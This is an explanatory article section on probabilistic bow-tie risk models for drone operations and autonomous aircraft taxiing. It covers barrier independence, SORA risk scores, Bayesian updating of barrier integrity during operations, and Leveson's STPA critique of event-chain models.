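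## 2018–2026: calculating risk and updating it during operations

The bow-tie diagrams for the drone trials included an estimate of each barrier's integrity. In *Towards a Rigorous Basis for Specific Operations Risk Assessment of UAS* (2018), Denney, Pai and Johnson explained how to calculate the probability of an accident from those estimates. They wanted to give a mathematical basis to the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a set of drone safety guidelines from JARUS, an international consortium of aviation authorities. In 2024, Denney and Pai described how engineers could revise such a calculation with data from operations.

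### From a threat to an accident

The calculation starts with one path from a threat to a top event. The top event occurs if the threat occurs and every barrier on the path fails. By the chain rule of probability, the path's probability is:

P(threat) × P(barrier 1 fails, given the threat) × P(barrier 2 fails, given the threat and the failure of barrier 1) × …

Engineers rarely know how often one barrier fails after another has already failed. Denney and colleagues therefore assume that barriers fail independently of each other and of the threat. Each conditional probability then becomes the barrier's fragility, f, which is one minus its integrity:

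P(path) = P(threat) × f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

To get from the top event to a consequence, they multiply again by the fragilities of the recovery barriers. The severity of the consequence stays the same throughout.

In his 2024 slides, Denney also lists the assumption that a threat with no barrier in its way always causes the top event. This tends to overstate the risk, since a light aircraft can cross the operating range without coming near a drone.

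Several paths can lead to the same event. Adding their probabilities would double-count the cases in which two paths occur together, so the authors use the inclusion-exclusion principle, which for two paths is P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). Suppose the causes in the diagram for hazard H1 lead to an airborne intrusion with probability 0.02, and those in the diagram for H2 with probability 0.03. If the two contributions are independent, the probability of an intrusion is 0.02 + 0.03 − 0.0006 = 0.0494.

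Engineers can get that total only from the whole safety architecture. Relying on one diagram would also make later results wrong. For example, if the same barriers follow the intrusion in both cases, a collision risk calculated from H1 alone would be about 40% of the correct figure.

The two contributions in the trials are not fully independent, because a drone crew's lack of situational awareness is a threat under both hazards. This has little effect on the total, which must lie between 0.03 and 0.05 however much the causes overlap. Dependence between barriers on a single path can have a much larger effect.

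### Five barriers against a collision

The 2018 paper includes a simplified diagram from the drone trials, with one threat, one top event and a midair collision as the consequence. It has five barriers:

| Barrier | Integrity | Fragility |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-based surveillance | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Avoidance maneuvers | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Emergency procedures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Independent flight abort | 0.999 | 0.001 |
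| Piloting actions | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The team estimated the integrities to the nearest order of magnitude, using failure data, simulations and manufacturers' specifications where it could and conservative assumptions otherwise. Surveillance appears twice on the path, with different controls each time, and AdvoCATE automatically reconciles the two occurrences.

Multiplying the five barriers' fragilities gives 5 × 10⁻⁹, so once the threat has occurred, all five fail about one time in 200 million. Even so, the barriers lower the collision's risk only from high to medium on the paper's scale, which combines probability with severity.

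The result depends heavily on the barriers failing independently. Suppose that a failure of surveillance always defeats the avoidance maneuvers, which rely on its warnings. The two barriers then fail together with probability 0.01 instead of 0.0001, and the probability that all five fail rises to 5 × 10⁻⁷. This makes a collision a hundred times more likely, although no barrier is less reliable on its own.

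A difference of this size could change a decision. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets a target of less than one midair collision per 10 million flight hours for most uncontrolled airspace. An operation could meet that target with almost 20 intrusions per flight hour under the original figure, but with only about one every five hours if the barriers are dependent. The target did not govern the NASA trials and is used here only as an illustration.

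Other barriers may depend on surveillance too, because a crew that has not noticed an intruder has no reason to abort the flight or warn local pilots. However dependent the five barriers are, they cannot all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails alone, which is one time in a thousand. The published integrities are therefore compatible with any joint failure probability up to 10⁻³, and the much lower figure of 5 × 10⁻⁹ needs a good argument that the barriers fail independently.

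### What can weaken a barrier

To calculate a barrier's integrity, Denney and colleagues treat its failure as the top event of a second, smaller bow-tie diagram. The threats in that diagram are escalation factors, and the barriers are the protections against them. For example, if one escalation factor occurs with probability 0.1 and its only protection has a fragility of 0.1, the main barrier's fragility is 0.01. For several escalation factors, the authors combine the paths by inclusion-exclusion.

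This gives engineers a reason for the number, but it includes only the weaknesses they have identified. If two barriers share an escalation factor, such as bad weather, engineers should not calculate the barriers' fragilities separately and multiply them, because both barriers will tend to fail on the same days.

To handle such cases, Denney and colleagues propose translating the safety architecture into a Bayesian network, a graph of uncertain quantities with arrows showing how they depend on each other. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it. An engineer could draw an arrow from surveillance to avoidance and give avoidance two probabilities of failure, one for when surveillance works and one for when it fails. In the example above, the second probability would be 1.

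A Bayesian network can also represent a barrier that is degraded, not just working or failed, and it can use a range of values when the barrier's integrity is uncertain. Engineers still have to find the conditional probabilities and know which variables depend directly on which others. The 2018 version of AdvoCATE used the simpler formulas with single values, and Denney's 2024 slides still list the independence of barriers, controls and threats as an assumption.

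Barriers that depend on people or software are also hard to quantify. A manufacturer can test thousands of identical switches, but no comparable test shows how often a crew will carry out an emergency procedure correctly. The authors suggest two approaches. Engineers can calculate the risk using only the barriers they can justifiably quantify, then use an assurance argument to explain why the others will reduce it enough. Or they can assume that a barrier they can't quantify is as likely to work as not, and calculate how much protection the measurable barriers must provide.

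In the drone example, the emergency procedures and piloting actions are the two barriers that most obviously depend on people. Leaving them out raises the probability that the barriers fail by a factor of only 20, from 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷. But people are also involved in the other three barriers, since someone has to watch the radar display and decide what to do.

### Adding and subtracting risk scores

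SORA uses a simpler method. An applicant finds the operation's ground risk class, a rating from 1 to 10 of the danger to people on the ground, and subtracts points for precautions such as a parachute. In version 1.0, precautions worth two points and one point lowered an operation from class 7 to class 4.

Denney and colleagues object that the classes are ordinal. An applicant can tell that class 7 is worse than class 5, but not how much worse, and a precaution worth two points is not guaranteed to reduce the risk by the difference between those two classes.

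Their numerical example has its scale backwards, with the lowest probabilities in class 7, but the objection still holds when the scale is corrected. Class 7 might then include probabilities up to 10⁻², class 6 up to 10⁻³ and class 5 up to 10⁻⁴. An operation at 10⁻² adds a precaution that is worth two points but reduces the probability only tenfold, to 10⁻³. The operation now belongs in class 6, but the subtraction 7 − 2 puts it in class 5, so the applicant claims at most a tenth of the actual risk.

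The paper makes another slip when it relates SORA's points to its own model. It equates a precaution's correction factor with the base-ten logarithm of the barrier's integrity, but the factor matches the logarithm of the barrier's fragility. A barrier with an integrity of 0.99 lets through one threat in a hundred, so its fragility is 0.01. The logarithm of 0.01 is −2, which gives a reduction of two points, while the logarithm of 0.99 is almost zero.

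The corrected version also shows that subtracting points is legitimate if every point stands for a factor of ten, because it is then the same as multiplying probabilities. JARUS moved toward such a scale in SORA 2.5, published in May 2024. The guidelines now explain that a precaution earns one point if it moves the number of people at risk into the next lower population band, which in most cases means a reduction of about 90%. The paper's criticism that the points had no stated meaning is therefore out of date for ground risk, although the factor of ten remains approximate.

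Another of their objections is now mostly out of date. They found nothing in SORA's own model to justify version 1.0 assigning a higher ground risk class to flights beyond the pilot's sight than to otherwise identical flights within it. In version 2.5, the initial class depends on the drone's size and speed and on the population below, and observing the ground during flight counts as a separate precaution. Johnson contributed to that version, but this does not establish that the 2018 paper prompted the changes.

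The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, added version 2.5 of SORA to its guidance on September 29, 2025, through *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025). The Finnish regulator, Traficom, says in *EASA has published the SORA 2.5 risk assessment methodology* (2026) that the decision behind version 2.0 remains valid. EASA still described 2.5 as the latest version in the June 2026 revision of its published drone rules. In May 2025, JARUS hoped to bring version 3.0 to a decision within 12 to 15 months, according to Unmanned Airspace's *JARUS plenary session discusses SORA 3.0 and regulation harmonisation*.

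### Revising the estimates after deployment

A risk estimate made before the first flight can become wrong as people change how they use a system. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) contrast the traditional view of safety cases with a dynamic approach. In the traditional view, a safety case supports a decision to approve a system, and a later need to change the argument suggests that it was invalid from the start. In a dynamic approach, engineers expect to compare the case with what happens in operation.

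Denney and Pai developed this approach in their 2024 paper on safety measurement. They focus mainly on practical drift, in which operators gradually relax precautions to improve performance. The change seems harmless because no accident follows, but the risk has risen above the level the regulator approved. Denney and Pai compare this to drivers keeping up with traffic that exceeds the speed limit.

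To detect drift, Denney and his colleagues attach safety indicators to the events and barriers of the architecture. Each indicator sets a threshold for something engineers can count over a period of exposure, such as no more than two barrier failures in ten uses. Engineers then feed the results into the risk model.

Their example is an aircraft that taxis along a runway by itself. A neural network estimates its position from optical sensors, and a conventional controller steers it along the centerline. The consequence to avoid is a lateral overrun, in which the aircraft runs off the side of the runway. In the scenario, the aircraft taxis at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, with poor visibility and no crosswind. One threat is that the centerline markings are hidden. A barrier called perception failover should then disengage the neural network, and emergency braking is the last protection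 if the aircraft strays too far.

Before deployment, perception failover works in 24 of 32 tests, so its estimated integrity is 24/32 = 0.75. Operators then allow the aircraft to deviate further before the network disengages, because this gets aircraft off the runway sooner. By the original standard, the barrier fails in four of the next ten taxi operations. Denney and Pai add the new results to the old ones:

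(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 0.7143

This is Bayesian updating with a beta distribution, with the earlier successes and failures as the starting evidence. The estimated probability of hidden markings also rises, from 0.05 to 0.0667. With both changes, the probability of an overrun rises from 1.5998 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.386 × 10⁻⁵ per taxi operation.

The new figure is 1.49 times the old one, but it falls in the same category of the risk matrix, so an operator who looked only at the category would miss the increase. Operators then also relax the emergency braking, which reduces its integrity to about 0.96. The probability of an overrun reaches 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, about 15 times the original figure, and the risk is no longer acceptable, even if no overrun has occurred.

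The example shows how small changes can combine, but its numbers are inconsistent. The barrier update is based on ten occasions when perception failover had to act, while the threat update is based on only four when the markings were hidden. These should be the same occasions. In the paper, the probability of hidden markings multiplied by the barrier's fragility rises by 52%. This understates the increase, which would be 78% if there were four occasions and the barrier failed on all of them, or 118% if there were ten.

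Pooling the results also assumes that the barrier's chance of success has stayed the same, but in this example operators changed it. The 32 earlier tests reflect the stricter setting, and including them raises the estimate from the 0.6 observed in operation to 0.7143. Ten taxi operations are too few to establish the new integrity on their own, but engineers could give the earlier tests less weight.

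Denney and Pai also want the indicators to match the assurance argument. The argument should work backward from each consequence to its causes, and claim that the barriers are effective and that the threats are as rare as the engineers assumed. Each measurable claim has an indicator. As a formal test, software could generate a skeleton argument from a set of indicators, then extract the indicators from that argument. The extracted set should be identical to the original.

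By 2024, AdvoCATE had a preliminary version of the measurement functions. It could import data from simulations or sensors and highlight indicators that had missed their thresholds. The risk calculation still used single values, so it did not show how uncertain the result was. The authors had worked through only one scenario and left calculating the combined risk across a whole architecture to future work. They intended the updates to be made between missions, over the life of a system or fleet, and not to guide decisions during a single taxi operation.

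Published uses of the method since then are hard to find, even by Denney and Pai. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), by other researchers, proposes a way to update confidence in individual claims during operation. It describes the two methods as complementary, since its own tracks confidence in the argument and the 2024 method tracks risk through the architecture. The paper suggests combining them but does not test the 2024 method on a working aircraft.

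### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, makes a more basic criticism of bow-tie diagrams that better data would not answer. She argues that many accidents are not chains of failures. In her lecture slides, *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, she includes bow-tie diagrams among tools that are 50 to 65 years old and unsuited to complex systems with a lot of software. She argues that dividing an accident into separate events works only if the events affect each other in simple and direct ways.

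One of her examples is the crash of a Tupolev Tu-204 in Moscow in 2012. The aircraft's software blocked the thrust reversers, which help an aircraft slow down, unless switches on the wheels showed that it had landed. The aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches did not activate. The pilots believed the reversers were deploying and applied high engine power to stop sooner. Instead, the engines pushed the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment.

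The software had followed its rule, and the pilots' action would have been right if the reversers had deployed. Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from who or what controls the aircraft and what information each controller has. Analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, or that could come too early, too late or not at all. Here, they would ask what happens if the pilots think the aircraft has landed but the software does not register a landing, or the reverse.

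Denney's team has a partial answer to Leveson's criticism. A safety architecture can include events that are not component failures, such as the intrusion in the drone trials. A barrier also counts as failed if it does not perform its safety function, even if every part works as designed. Engineers could therefore include the blocked reversers in a bow-tie diagram, and a Bayesian network could represent the connection between the software and the pilots. The 2024 paper addresses another of Leveson's complaints, that older methods neglect how systems change over time.

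The Moscow accident still fits the probability model poorly. In the model, a failed barrier leaves the threat unchanged, because multiplying by a fragility can never increase a probability. In the accident, the attempt to recover made the situation worse. Engineers could add the mistaken use of engine power as a new event, but only if they had anticipated it. The graph also has no cycles, so it cannot directly show a pilot and a machine repeatedly reacting to each other. Denney himself calls barrier models an "event-chain model of risk".

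Leveson, who developed STPA, reports that hundreds of evaluations have compared it with traditional methods and that all of them favor it. Her slides do not describe a comparison with safety architectures. Finding more ways for an accident to happen also does not give a regulator an estimate of how likely each one is, and Leveson lists better estimates of likelihood among her research goals. Engineers could use STPA to find dangerous interactions and then add them to a safety architecture, as long as they can represent them as events and barriers.
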